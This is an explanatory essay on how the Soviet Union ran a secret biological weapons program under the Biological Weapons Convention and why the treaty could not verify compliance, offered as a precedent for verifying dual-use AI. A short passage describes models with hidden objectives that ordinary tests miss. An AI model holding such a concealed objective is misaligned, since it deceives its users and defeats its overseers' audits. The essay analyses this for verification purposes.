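# The Soviet biological weapons program as a precedent for verifying dual-use AI

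## What does the Biological Weapons Convention ban, and how could a breach be recognized?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a treaty under which states give up all germ and toxin weapons. It opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a web page from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), lists 189 parties. The Soviet Union, the United States and the United Kingdom were the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official papers. While the Soviet Union was a party, it ran a large offensive biological weapons program, part of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization of institutes and plants.

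Outsiders had trouble recognizing that program largely because such work relies on dual-use equipment, meaning equipment usable for both permitted and prohibited purposes. A fermenter, a tank in which microbes multiply, can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon strain. A freezer full of dangerous cultures may belong to a diagnostic laboratory. An aerosol chamber, in which researchers expose animals to airborne germs, can measure how well a vaccine protects or how well an agent infects. Outlawing fermenters would outlaw a good part of medicine, so the drafters of the BWC banned a purpose rather than the equipment itself.

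### Article I and the general purpose criterion

Under Article I, a party may never make, obtain or keep biological agents or toxins whose types and quantities have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Under this rule, called the general purpose criterion, no microbe is illegal in itself. A vaccine institute may hold anthrax cultures, but it breaks the treaty if it holds far more than vaccine work could explain. Because the treaty has no list of forbidden organisms, it also covers organisms that nobody had thought of in 1972. Bijl, Cürük and Ding, in *The INTENT Framework*, argue that even a pathogen designed with artificial intelligence falls under the old wording, because what counts is its intended use.

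Another clause of Article I bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. This comes closer to a ban on objects, but states have disagreed over which items it covers. Switzerland reserved the right to decide this for itself. The United States objected, holding that the clause covers only items whose design shows that they could have no other use or that they were intended for the banned one. The arms control specialist Jozef Goldblat remarks in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (1997) that few items would meet this test.

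The treaty permits a wide range of peaceful work. According to Goldblat, the negotiators took "prophylactic" to cover medical activity such as diagnosis, therapy and immunization, and "protective" to cover masks, clothing, filters, detectors and decontamination equipment. They explicitly ruled out keeping germs to deter an enemy or to retaliate. Nobody settled what "other peaceful purposes" means. The treaty does not restrict research at all, and Goldblat suggests this may be because research toward a civilian product is so hard to tell from research toward a military one. A defensive program may need the agent it defends against, so it can lawfully hold much of what an offensive program would.

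Whether a stock breaches the treaty then depends on its "justification", which the treaty gives little help in judging. The parties have never agreed how much of an agent a given peaceful purpose needs, and the treaty does not require them to declare what they hold or what they do with it. Goldblat concludes that nobody can say with confidence how large a stock would be a violation.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of the 1990s also defines weapons by purpose, but its drafters added lists of chemicals, threshold quantities and a standing inspectorate. *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* (Revill, 2024) reports that the inspectorate carried out 241 facility inspections per year before the pandemic. The BWC has a support unit of four people and had a total budget of $2.1 million in 2023, while the chemical inspectorate spent more than $32 million on verification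 alone in 2022. More money would not fully close this gap, because living organisms multiply and a stock below a threshold can exceed it within a day.

### What a suspicious state can do

Several articles set duties that no one checks. Article II gave each party nine months to destroy its weapons or divert them to peaceful use. Article III forbids passing them to anyone, and Article IV requires each party to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its own territory. A state that joins does not have to say whether it has ever had such weapons or prove that it has destroyed them. The United States announced that it had destroyed its stockpile, while the Soviet Union falsely stated that it possessed nothing the treaty prohibited. The BWC lacks a baseline declaration, a full account of past and present activity that inspectors can compare with what they find.

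A state that suspects another of a breach can invoke Article V, which vaguely commits the parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems. At the first review conference, in 1980, Sweden pressed for a standing committee to establish the facts before political debate began, but the conference agreed only that any party could call a consultative meeting of experts, open to all parties. No party did so until 1997, when Cuba accused the United States of using an aircraft to spread *Thrips palmi*, an insect that had ravaged Cuba's potato crop. UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), a study from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, records that both governments were content with how the meeting went, though it did not determine whether the accusation was true. Bijl and colleagues note that Denmark and the Netherlands doubted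 that the treaty covers insects.

Under Article VI, a party that "finds" another in breach may lodge a complaint with the United Nations Security Council, with all possible evidence, and every party must cooperate if the Council starts an investigation. This order is awkward because the accuser has to reach its finding before the investigation, and Goldblat points out that only a few states have the means to gather such evidence. The vote is a larger obstacle, since a resolution needs the support of nine of the Council's fifteen members and no veto from the five permanent ones, which include Russia and previously included the Soviet Union. A proposal during the negotiations that the permanent members waive their veto, at least for investigations, failed. When the United States raised a suspicious outbreak of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, the matter never went to the Council, which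 UNIDIR explains by the likelihood of a Soviet veto.

Russia was the first state to use Article VI. In 2022, after invading Ukraine, it accused the United States and Ukraine of weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, describes the charge as an escalation of a decade-old disinformation campaign. Russia called a consultative meeting under Article V, then asked the Security Council for an investigation. Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) noted that the Council had never before ordered an investigation into a breach of the BWC. Arms Control Today reports that Russia and China voted for the investigation, the United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against, and ten members abstained. It also notes that the treaty does not explain how such an investigation would work. The proposal needed nine votes, and even with nine it would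 have failed because the three members that voted against it have vetoes.

The procedure thus failed to test an accusation that most of the Council evidently did not believe, just as it had been useless for an earlier one that turned out to be right. Goldblat had pointed out in 1997 that a state under false suspicion has no impartial body that can clear it, and that reckless accusers face no consequences.

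The United Nations Secretary-General can investigate alleged use of biological weapons under a mechanism separate from the treaty. Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022), in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, stress that this is very different from checking for development or stockpiling. Investigators of alleged use can study the victims and the outbreak, but a secret production program may leave neither, so inspectors have to look inside laboratories, factories and stores to find it.

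To make up for some of this, the parties agreed on confidence-building measures at the 1986 review conference and expanded them in 1991. These are yearly declarations on subjects such as high-containment laboratories, biodefense programs, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks and past weapons work. The commitment to file them is political, and no outside body checks them, so they are only as reliable as the governments that write them are candid. Participation was poor for decades. Suresh reports in *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* that it reached a record in 2022 and 2023, when a little over half of the parties filed. Russia acknowledged the Soviet violation in its 1992 declaration, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

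### Why the 1972 text had no inspections

The states that negotiated the convention chose to leave out inspectors, and respectable people defended that choice at the time. In 1968, when Britain proposed to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, its minister Fred Mulley told the disarmament committee in Geneva that verification was impossible "in the sense of the term as we normally use it". Accounts differ over what Britain then wanted. Asia Times' *Nobody is checking on bioweapons violations* (2021) describes an original plan with declared facilities and on-site inspections by an international agency. UNIDIR's account, which is better documented and draws on Mulley's speech itself, describes a government that thought a fully effective system was impossible to devise and proposed substitutes, among them a duty of the Secretary-General to investigate complaints of use.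 Either way, the controls in the British proposal were dropped during bargaining between Washington and Moscow.

The decisive event on the American side came on November 25, 1969, when President Nixon renounced all methods of biological warfare. He ordered the disposal of existing stocks without waiting for a treaty, and in February 1970 the White House extended the decision to toxins. This made an agreement easier to reach. It probably also weakened the case for insisting on inspections, since a government that has already disarmed gains something from other governments' promises even if nobody checks them.

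The renunciation rested on a judgment that biological weapons had little military use. Britain had ended its own offensive program in 1956 because it saw no useful military purpose for germs beside nuclear bombs. Goldblat reports that the negotiators also considered biological weapons unpredictable and of limited value in combat, so they thought a cheat would gain no significant advantage and a ban without verification carried no serious risk. They would not ban chemical weapons without intrusive checks, because armies had used those and might want them again. The BWC was meant mainly to guard against future scientific advances that could make germ weapons attractive.

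The last reason the treaty has no verification provisions is that the Soviet Union made their absence a condition of its support. Moscow at first insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons. On March 30, 1971, the Soviet Union and its allies broke the deadlock by introducing a draft limited to biological weapons and toxins, according to the U.S. Department of State's official history, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological…*. Suresh writes that Soviet officials feared inspections would be a cover for American intelligence operations. That fear may have been sincere, but it also suited a government that, in her account, did not intend to comply. The two superpowers submitted identical drafts in August, and in December the General Assembly commended the resulting treaty by 110 votes to none. France abstained, in part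 because it considered the international controls inadequate.

France had the stronger argument. The case for an unverified ban depended on every government sharing the British and American view that germ weapons had little military value, and the program the Soviet Union went on to build suggests that its leaders did not share that view.

### Why this history bears on artificial intelligence

Governments and companies discussing limits on artificial intelligence face a version of the fermenter problem. Most advanced AI systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input, such as a question, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The learned numbers in that arithmetic, called weights, determine how the network behaves. An automated process called training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs come close to what the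 developer rewards. A trained network is usually called a model. The file for a large model contains many billions of weights, with no labels to indicate what any of them is for.

Dual-use AI is a model that can serve both permitted and prohibited purposes. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help engineers repair them and intruders exploit them. A harder case is a hidden objective, which is a goal or conditional behavior that a model has but its developer does not disclose or does not know about. For instance, a model might give sound advice to everyone except users from one particular organization, and ordinary tests would not reveal the exception. A model audit is an examination of a model's behavior, internals or training record to look for such objectives.

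The Soviet case is relevant to AI because a model, like a laboratory, can look the same whether its purpose is peaceful or not, and the BWC is governments' longest trial of a ban based on purpose. The comparison is imperfect because a model's developer may not know what it will do under untested conditions, while someone in a Soviet institute always knew what the cultures were for.

### Capability, activity and intent

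Someone verifying a promise of this kind may try to establish capability, activity or intent. Capability is what a site or a model could do, as indicated by the volume of a site's fermenters and the strains in its freezer, or by a model's skill at breaking into computers. Activity is what people have done with the site or model, such as which agents they grew and in what amounts, or what data they trained the model on and which tasks they gave it. Intent is the purpose of that activity.

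Capability is usually the easiest of these to observe, but in biology it is weak evidence of a breach because it is so common. Revill counts about 17,000 institutions that published work on biology in 2022 alone. Activity is stronger evidence, but it is easier to hide or to clean away before a visit, and it can also be ambiguous. For example, both vaccine research and weapons research can involve testing an airborne agent on animals. No instrument measures intent. Goldblat states that hostile intentions, like any others, cannot be verified, and Lentzos, the biosecurity scholar who also wrote the UNIDIR study, treats judgments of compliance as a matter of managing how states perceive the intent behind each other's dual-use capacities.

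To get around this difficulty, Bijl and colleagues propose grading facilities in four tiers by signs that an auditor can see, such as unexplained stocks of dangerous agents, missing safety plans, vague research aims or a refusal of outside review. The worst grade would justify an investigation without any proof of hostile purpose. The scheme would catch carelessness and open obstruction, but it looks weaker against a state that prepares its paperwork well, and an underfunded hospital laboratory might score worse than a disciplined weapons institute. Bijl and colleagues concede that it can blur the line between unintentional failures and deliberate violations.

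Article I of the BWC names activities such as developing, producing and stockpiling, but for agents and toxins, the purpose determines whether those activities are lawful. The general purpose criterion lets investigators test purpose indirectly, by checking whether the stated peaceful purpose would account for the types and quantities actually present. If a plant's operators say it makes vaccine, investigators can ask how many doses it makes, who they are for, and why the tanks are so large.

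## How did the Soviet Union hide weapons work inside civilian institutes?

The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons since 1928, mostly in its own laboratories and by breeding and selecting natural microbes. By the late 1960s the program was making little progress, and military commanders considered ending it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives two probable reasons, that most senior officers believed nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary and that Soviet biology was in a poor state. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Stalin, and later Khrushchev, to suppress modern genetics, and the ban lasted until Khrushchev fell in 1964. The program recovered because a biochemist with friends in the Kremlin wanted money for the new biology and gave the military a reason to pay for it.

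### A biochemist's proposal and a secret decree

Yuri Ovchinnikov joined the Communist Party at 28 and became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties. Soon afterward he was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. He also advised the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK), which coordinated all industrial production for the armed forces. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov heard from Western colleagues about the work that was leading to genetic engineering, feared the Soviet Union would fall hopelessly behind, and concluded that only a military argument would bring quick support.

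In 1970 or early 1971, Ovchinnikov sent the party's Central Committee a memorandum on the need to develop weapons with the new techniques. The text is still secret. Historians know of its contents through Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who defected to Britain in 1989 and had heard about them from friends in the Academy. Slides on the research of Zilinskas and his colleague Milton Leitenberg, from the University of Maryland security studies center CISSM, list three other scientists as co-signatories. Ovchinnikov supposedly remarked that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas acknowledges that the remark may be apocryphal, but several former weapons scientists told him and Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov cared little for weapons research and wanted influence and money to hand out. If they were right, the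 civilian science in the later institutes served as camouflage but was also a large part of what the program's chief promoter had wanted.

Ovchinnikov needed a military ally and found one in Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, a physician who ran the older program as head of the General Staff's 7th Directorate. Smirnov was defending the program against colleagues who thought it useless, and genetic engineering gave him a new argument, especially if the United States was working on it too. Zilinskas believes Smirnov told doubters that President Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons was a trick and that the American program had moved into universities and private companies.

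It is hard to know how many Soviet leaders believed this. KGB officers told the program's scientists that the Americans were doing the same work, and Soviet military intelligence habitually exaggerated American strength. Until mid-1971, American agencies also deliberately fed Soviet intelligence false information about American germ weapons, including, after Nixon's announcement, the claim that a covert program continued. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 book, reports that the two historians call this deception "a horrendous mistake by the United States". It may have mattered less than that. According to CISSM, no available Politburo document mentions the false information, and none of the former participants whom the historians interviewed had heard of it.

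The sequence of events is the well-documented part of the program's founding. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson 2025) draws on visits to 16 former Soviet weapons sites and interviews with more than 100 of the program's scientists. Smithson writes that in 1971 the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, launched the modern program with a classified joint decree. That same year, Soviet diplomats proposed their draft of the BWC. In 1972, when the Soviet Union signed the treaty, the Council of Ministers created a secret interagency council on molecular biology and genetics to advise on and supervise all the weapons work. In 1973, another joint decree created Biopreparat as the civilian industrial cover for carrying out the council's decisions. The General Staff meanwhile abolished the 7th Directorate and gave the new program to a 15th Directorate,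 again under Smirnov.

*Biopreparat* (Chas Bartolome, 2022) dates the organization's founding to 1971, and some histories date it to 1974, probably because they are referring to different steps. According to Zilinskas, the secret edict of 1971 ordered Biopreparat's creation, and the decree of 1973 followed from it. In April 1974 the Main Administration of the Microbiological Industry, a civilian agency, issued the order that formally set up the association, and in June the agency transferred existing plants to Biopreparat.

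In 1974 the government also issued a public edict to speed up biotechnology for medicine, agriculture and industry. The policy was real and the country badly needed it, but it also provided a published explanation for any new institutes, new fermenters and sudden demand for young microbiologists that a foreigner might notice.

### Who gave the orders

On paper, Biopreparat belonged to the microbiological industry, which later became part of a civilian ministry for medical and microbiological products. In practice, its chain of command ran through the military. One Politburo member was responsible for the defense industry, and successive general secretaries received briefings on the weapons program and approved its main directives. Smithson reports that Mikhail Gorbachev signed a five-year plan worth a billion dollars in the winter of 1987. Party documents referred to the subject as "special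 problems".

The VPK turned such decisions into work plans. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) is the memoir of Ken Alibek, a military doctor who was Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 until 1992 and then left for the United States. He remembers nearly three hundred projects in the VPK's last five-year plan. A special directorate followed each one until the result was ready for the Ministry of Defense, which Biopreparat's staff called "the Customer". In Smithson's account, the ministry's 15th Directorate also funded Biopreparat, provided most of its staff, supervised its work, and coordinated it with the work of about a dozen military institutes.

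Other parts of the state did smaller amounts of the weapons work. The Ministry of Agriculture ran research on diseases of crops and livestock, the Ministry of Health had its institutes look for promising pathogens, and five institutes of the Academy of Sciences contributed research. Each ministry kept the secret work in separate offices with their own planning committees, so a senior official could spend a career at the ministry without learning of it.

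Zilinskas says that even within the General Staff only a few people knew an expansion was being considered, and that the program had a higher classification than the nuclear one. He attributes this to the treaty, because the government could boast of its nuclear weapons, which were lawful, but could not acknowledge a germ weapon after 1972.

### How the cover worked

A legend is a prepared cover story that explains a site's equipment and work as peaceful. Biopreparat's legend was that it was a pharmaceutical and biotechnology enterprise, which was easier to believe because it was partly true. Many of its plants made veterinary and medical products for Soviet customers and export, and foreign firms did business with it. *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Rimmington's history of Biopreparat, is based partly on Russian state archives and uses interviews with British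 bioscience companies that had dealt with the organization.

CISSM puts the civilian share of the work at 15 percent. In principle, the general purpose criterion could have exposed such an imbalance, because making medicines would have occupied only a small part of a plant's tanks and staff. But an inspector would have needed reliable production figures to show this, and Smithson notes that falsifying output was routine in the Soviet planned economy. Managers across the country reported goods they had not made, so it was not unusual for a factory's books not to match its equipment.

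A weapons institute could produce genuine peaceful results. The army's institute at Kirov developed a live anthrax vaccine in the years before the Second World War, and veterinarians gave it to 140 million animals in 1960. Soviet livestock deaths from anthrax fell from 30,500 in 1947 to 3,500 in 1960. From about 1953, the same institute was also the lead agency for all Soviet biological weapons research. If an inspector had asked why the institute kept anthrax cultures, its staff could have truthfully cited the vaccine and supporting figures without revealing the weapons work.

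The civilian name also hid where Biopreparat's money and people came from, so an outsider looking there for an army budget line or an army laboratory would have found neither. Every officer at Biopreparat had a cover identity as an ordinary scientist. Alibek was a colonel but never wore his uniform, and he carried two versions of the internal passport that all Soviet citizens needed, one showing his military rank and the other describing him as a civilian employee. The Ministry of Trade covertly bought equipment and animals abroad, while the KGB obtained unusual strains there.

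The addresses of Biopreparat and its institutes revealed little. Biopreparat was P.O. Box A-1063, and the institutes had postbox numbers too. Alibek remarks that the Moscow headquarters also had an uninformative official name. Only some of the scientists lived in the remote, unmapped closed cities that Smithson describes. Pasechnik's institute was in Leningrad, and the headquarters occupied a nineteenth-century vodka merchant's mansion on a small Moscow street. Guards and the KGB protected these urban sites. Two KGB departments in every institute controlled security, all communications, and the documents and records, including the books of weapons "recipes".

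The remaining method, standby production capacity, was probably the hardest to detect. The map in Alibek's memoir has a separate symbol for reserve mobilization facilities, plants that would make weapon agents only in wartime. CISSM lists Berdsk, Omutninsk and Penza among the places with production or mobilization plants. Smithson reports that the Soviet Union regularly tested techniques, equipment and facilities to make sure production could start at short notice. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, one building held ten fermenters, each four stories high and holding 20,000 liters.

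A plant of this kind can spend decades making ordinary goods. It holds no weapon agent or stockpile, so an inspector who samples everything may find nothing wrong. The evidence of its purpose is a mobilization order in a safe and perhaps some seed cultures in a cold room, and a vaccine maker may lawfully hold cultures of the same organism. The only visible sign is more capacity than the goods require. But by Alibek's estimate, the VPK effectively controlled two thirds of all Soviet industrial enterprises, so spare capacity and a connection to the military did not point to biological weapons in particular.

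### What an honest scientist could have told an inspector

These arrangements would have failed if every employee had known what the work was for, so managers limited how much each person was told. Smithson describes four levels of access, and scientists at every level signed pledges of strict secrecy.

Newcomers at the lowest level had usually accepted what looked like a normal research job, such as studying what makes a bacterium or virus cause disease. Many grew suspicious because they were not allowed to talk with colleagues in neighboring laboratories and some buildings had unusual security. An honest scientist at this level could have told an inspector which organism the laboratory was using and which experiments it was running. If the inspector asked about the purpose of the work, the scientist would have given the scientific one and could have added only that the rules were strange.

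The best of these people moved up to a second level, where they learned that they were part of a secret weapons-related program. Their superiors told them that it served only to defend the country against an aggressive American program. These scientists would have been the most difficult witnesses for an inspector. The BWC permits defensive work, so this explanation covered nearly everything a visitor might see, and because the scientists believed it, even someone skilled at spotting liars would not have caught them in a lie.

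At the third level, staff learned that the work was offensive and received an overview of selected weapons projects. A truthful witness from this group could have established the breach, but not the program's size or where else it operated. Staff at the fourth level knew about specific weapons and some of the connections between them, but rarely knew everything that went on in their own institute. Only the top staff, such as Alibek, had access to information on the program as a whole, though Zilinskas cautions that Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made its decisions.

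CISSM describes a simpler scheme with three tiers. The "open legend" was that the institute did civilian work, and the "closed legend" was that it did secret defensive work. People with the third degree of knowledge, which required an F clearance, knew that the purpose was offensive. The two accounts are consistent if the F clearance covers the upper two of Smithson's levels. According to CISSM, 30 of the 4,200 employees at Vector, the large virus institute in Siberia, had the clearance. If inspectors had interviewed 20 employees at random, they would have had about a 13 percent chance of meeting at least one of the 30. They would more likely have met the directors, who knew the purpose and had a legend rehearsed for visitors.

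More staff may have known the purpose of their work than the clearance lists imply. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, later said that only someone very naive could have failed to understand it. Former staff had reasons to claim ignorance, but Domaradskij may also have had reasons to spread the guilt. Biopreparat's scientists also say that nobody told them about the BWC. This is plausible, since *Pravda* reported the treaty's entry into force without printing the articles that contain the ban and the duty to destroy stocks. The military institutes did tell their scientists about the treaty, but claimed that the Americans were breaking it.

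Scientists could not safely share their suspicions. The KGB spied on them constantly, there was no independent newspaper or court to hear a complaint, and many who privately objected to the work felt that they could not resign without severe consequences. They also stood to lose good pay, access to special shops and the prospect of awards. An inspector would have had to offer protection before expecting anyone above the second level to speak candidly.

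### How large was the program, and who says so?

Smithson estimates that the program employed about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians. Roughly 30,000 worked at Biopreparat, 15,000 under the 15th Directorate, and about 10,000 at Ministry of Agriculture sites. She gives no number for the Ministry of Health, the Academy and everyone else, but her other figures leave about 10,000 for them.

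Sources agree less on the number of sites. Smithson gives 40 to 50 facilities for the entire program and just under 40 for Biopreparat, yet the military, agricultural, health and Academy institutes she lists would bring the total to about 75. Alibek writes of more than 40 sites. CISSM names five main Biopreparat facilities and adds 40 more, while The Irish Times' *Bitter legacy of Soviet Union's germ warfare research* reports that Biopreparat had 19 research institutes and six production plants. No official list exists, and the total depends on whether one counts workshops, plants that were idle until wartime, and institutes where a single laboratory did secret work.

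Much of this arithmetic relies on Alibek's account. Smithson cites his memoir for all of the staff figures, usually alongside other works, but it is the only work she cites for the agricultural figure. The memoir is also a main source for claims about yearly output, such as 20 tons of smallpox virus. The CIA and the U.S. Department of Defense concluded that Alibek exaggerated how much agent the Soviet Union could make or did make in a year. Yet Americans who later visited plants such as Stepnogorsk were astonished by their capacity. Both judgments may be right, because a plant built for war can have an enormous capacity and make very little in peacetime.

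Alibek's account of missiles is more doubtful. His memoir opens with a 1988 meeting where officers asked him how quickly Biopreparat could supply anthrax for the SS-18, a giant intercontinental missile. Smithson accepts that the missile had a biological role. Leitenberg and Zilinskas flatly reject the claim and say that no such system was ever completed or tested, and CISSM adds that the story was missing from Alibek's debriefings. Alibek himself writes that before the meeting he had never met anyone from the unit that armed missiles, and that Biopreparat paid little attention to how the military would deploy its weapons. He is probably most reliable on the institutes he helped run and least reliable on what happened after the military took delivery.

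The best check on him is the roughly 900-page history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who researched it for about a decade. They interviewed roughly a dozen scientists from the program and dozens of other people, and compared these accounts with one another and with the few documents they could get. According to FAS, the official archives are closed, and Russia has made it a crime to reveal information about the old program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas warn that large gaps remain. They could not establish whether the weapons were meant for use against the United States, China or Europe, or in what circumstances they would have been used. The literature therefore supports little more than order-of-magnitude estimates of staff numbers and tons of agent.

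### Was Biopreparat the core or the edge?

Alibek calls Biopreparat the "hub" of a secret empire, and Chas Bartolome places the entire network under its direction. Rimmington's publisher more cautiously describes it as an important component. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the exchange visits among Britain, the United States and Russia in the early 1990s, considered it peripheral. He thought it made the program look respectable, contributed expertise and resources, and passed technology to a military side that no foreign inspector ever entered.

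Biopreparat's size and work suggest that it belonged to the program's core rather than its periphery. It had nearly half of the program's estimated staff and twice as many people as the 15th Directorate. It did most of the known work in genetic engineering, which was the reason for starting the new program. It also took over a central task from the army. After anthrax leaked from the army's plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979, the authorities closed the plant and moved its anthrax production to Biopreparat's facility at Stepnogorsk.

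The military decided what Biopreparat would do and paid for it. The Ministry of Defense ran the test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea, where its staff exposed animals to agents in the open air. According to CISSM, every agent the Soviet Union produced and stockpiled came from the older generation, without genetic modification, and the engineered agents were only ready by 1990. If this is right, the military laboratories contributed more to the arsenal than the new institutes did. Smithson disagrees and reports that antibiotic-resistant strains of plague and anthrax became weapons. Her account of the agents relies heavily on Alibek and other veterans of the program, so the question remains open.

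The disagreement also stems from the evidence, because nearly everyone who has talked about the program came from Biopreparat. According to Zilinskas, the officers and officials who ran the program have never spoken or written about it except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Histories will therefore tend to focus on Biopreparat, whatever its actual importance. Kelly's judgment deserves more credit than that coverage suggests, at least on command, testing and weapons, though he had no better information about the military institutes than anyone else.

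The BWC binds the state, so proof of weapons work at one pharmaceutical institute would prove a violation by the Soviet Union. A clean result would prove far less. Biopreparat could develop a hardier strain for a weapon, which the treaty forbids but which is easy to pass off as permitted research, and hand it to a military laboratory to be tested and fitted to a bomb. An inspector allowed into only the civilian institutes would see the ambiguous work but not the work that revealed its purpose, which took place at military sites outside the agreement. Opening or converting the civilian institutes would not close that gap, since the military institutes had existed before Biopreparat and could continue without it.

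Three of the Soviet program's military biological institutes, at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, are still closed to outsiders. Leitenberg and Zilinskas acknowledge that they do not know what has happened there since 1992. They think Russia may have kept parts of an offensive program, but that the situation may also be better than outsiders fear.

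## What did Western governments know, and what did defectors add?

For most of the program's existence, Western analysts relied on aerial and satellite photographs, Soviet scientific journals, intercepted communications, and the accounts of people who had left the country. Their suspicions were broadly correct, but they could not prove them and got many details wrong.

### Photographs, journals and estimates

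German intelligence files pointed to the Soviet army's test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea, and overhead photographs from 1957 showed the buildings and security of a military installation there. In a 1965 report described by Smithson, American analysts nevertheless declined to classify the island as a biological test site. They could see towers and one or two buildings at each of five test areas, but the grids on the ground were small and did not resemble those at American proving grounds or at the Soviet chemical proving ground. The island also lacked a sophisticated airstrip, and an inhabited island lay only three miles away. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, still called it only a "candidate" test site.

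The analysts had expected a Soviet germ site to look like the proving grounds they already knew, and sharper photographs would not have corrected that assumption. Photographs helped even less with factories and laboratories. At Stepnogorsk, an analyst could identify the bunkers, but nothing on the outside of the other buildings revealed the production lines inside.

In February 1969, the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Soviet chemical and biological weapons. CIA's *Secretariat Summary of USIB Agenda for 13 February* (1969) describes it as a scheduled update, requested on the Army's behalf, that replaced a 1964 estimate of biological weapons. The analysts believed that Soviet scientists were trying to make pathogens more virulent and able to survive longer in the air, and that the Soviet Union could retaliate in kind against a biological attack. They doubted that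 it would strike first, because its officers distrusted weapons with delayed and unpredictable effects and because the political cost would be high.

Smithson reports that this analysis informed President Nixon's renunciation later that year, but she considers the analysis badly wrong. She contrasts it with a later Soviet doctrine that called for biological attacks alongside nuclear ones in a total war. Her judgment seems a little harsh, since many Soviet commanders did doubt the weapons at the time. The estimate became outdated about two years later, when the new program began. British and American officials continued to assume that a state with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones.

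By the 1980s, American analysts were more suspicious. Those who reviewed Soviet scientific publications agreed that the country was trying to genetically engineer pathogens and develop a new class of agents. The publications also suggested that ministries other than defense might be involved. Other reports from the decade placed at least seven military facilities in the program and identified the secret interagency science council as its supervisor. All of this was broadly right. But published biological research is usually lawful, so the reviewers had to infer its military purpose.

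According to the journalist David Hoffman, whom Smithson cites, the CIA's chief of arms control, Doug MacEachin, complained that the estimates had never had much credibility: "They went beyond the evidence too many times." MacEachin could be right even though the estimates' main conclusion was true. Officials who had watched analysts overreach had a reason to discount the next warning. The best-known warning concerned an outbreak of disease.

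### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometers east of Moscow. A military microbiology facility called Compound 19 stood in the south of the city. In October, a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt published the first report abroad, describing a germ accident that had killed perhaps thousands. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, trace the American reaction through declassified documents. Also in October, the CIA passed on an émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths but concluded that it did not have enough evidence to blame an illegal store of germs.

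Early in 1980 the newspaper printed more details, including an explosion at a secret installation. American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepts from the previous spring. They found what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and signs that the Soviet defense minister had visited the city. They had held this material for most of a year but saw little significance in it until they learned from a rumor where to look.

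Four Soviet informants supplied much of the other evidence. Smithson says the most important was a physician who had talked with doctors treating the patients. The symptoms did not fit anthrax caught by eating infected meat or through a cut in the skin, which left inhalation as the remaining route.

In March 1980, the American agencies gave their joint view in the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. They concluded that an accident at the military facility had caused the outbreak, and they argued from the number of victims that the facility had held more agent than any peaceful purpose would require. They were trying to apply the general purpose criterion by using deaths to estimate a stock that nobody could inspect. Every agency except the State Department saw a "high probability" that the facility still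 had an active weapons program. The State Department agreed that weapons stocks were involved but found too little evidence of current production.

### The contaminated-meat story

The Soviet government blamed the outbreak on bad meat. Anthrax was common among livestock in the region, and on March 24, 1980, the news agency Tass accused Washington of inventing the rest of the story to damage relations and speed up the arms race. Later that year, Soviet medical and veterinary journals reported that anthrax had broken out among animals south of the city and that people had caught it from their meat and hides.

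The American explanation also had a weakness. Experts thought inhaled anthrax made people ill within two to six days, yet people in Sverdlovsk kept dying for nearly two months. American analysts therefore proposed that some victims had inhaled spores in early April and others had later eaten meat from cattle contaminated by the same cloud.

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime supporter of a ban on germ weapons, to review the evidence. Most of the informants were repeating what Soviet doctors had told them, and he noticed that none had described intestinal anthrax, although the American theory implied there should have been some cases. An American professor who spoke Russian and had been living in Sverdlovsk that April told Meselson he had seen nothing unusual. Other scientists pointed out that even if spores had escaped, they might have come from lawful defensive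 research.

A second American accusation made the first harder to believe. In the early 1980s, in what became known as the "yellow rain" affair, the Reagan administration charged that the Soviet Union had developed toxins from molds and supplied them to allied forces in Laos, Vietnam and Cambodia, and that the toxins had killed thousands there. Investigators, including Meselson, eventually found the charge unsubstantiated, and CISSM states that the Soviet program never produced such toxins. But American officials had presented the two cases together. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a public booklet from 1986, condemns the offensive program and the toxin transfers in a single sentence. Wampler and Blanton think the failure of the toxin charge probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about Sverdlovsk, since both claims came from the same agencies.

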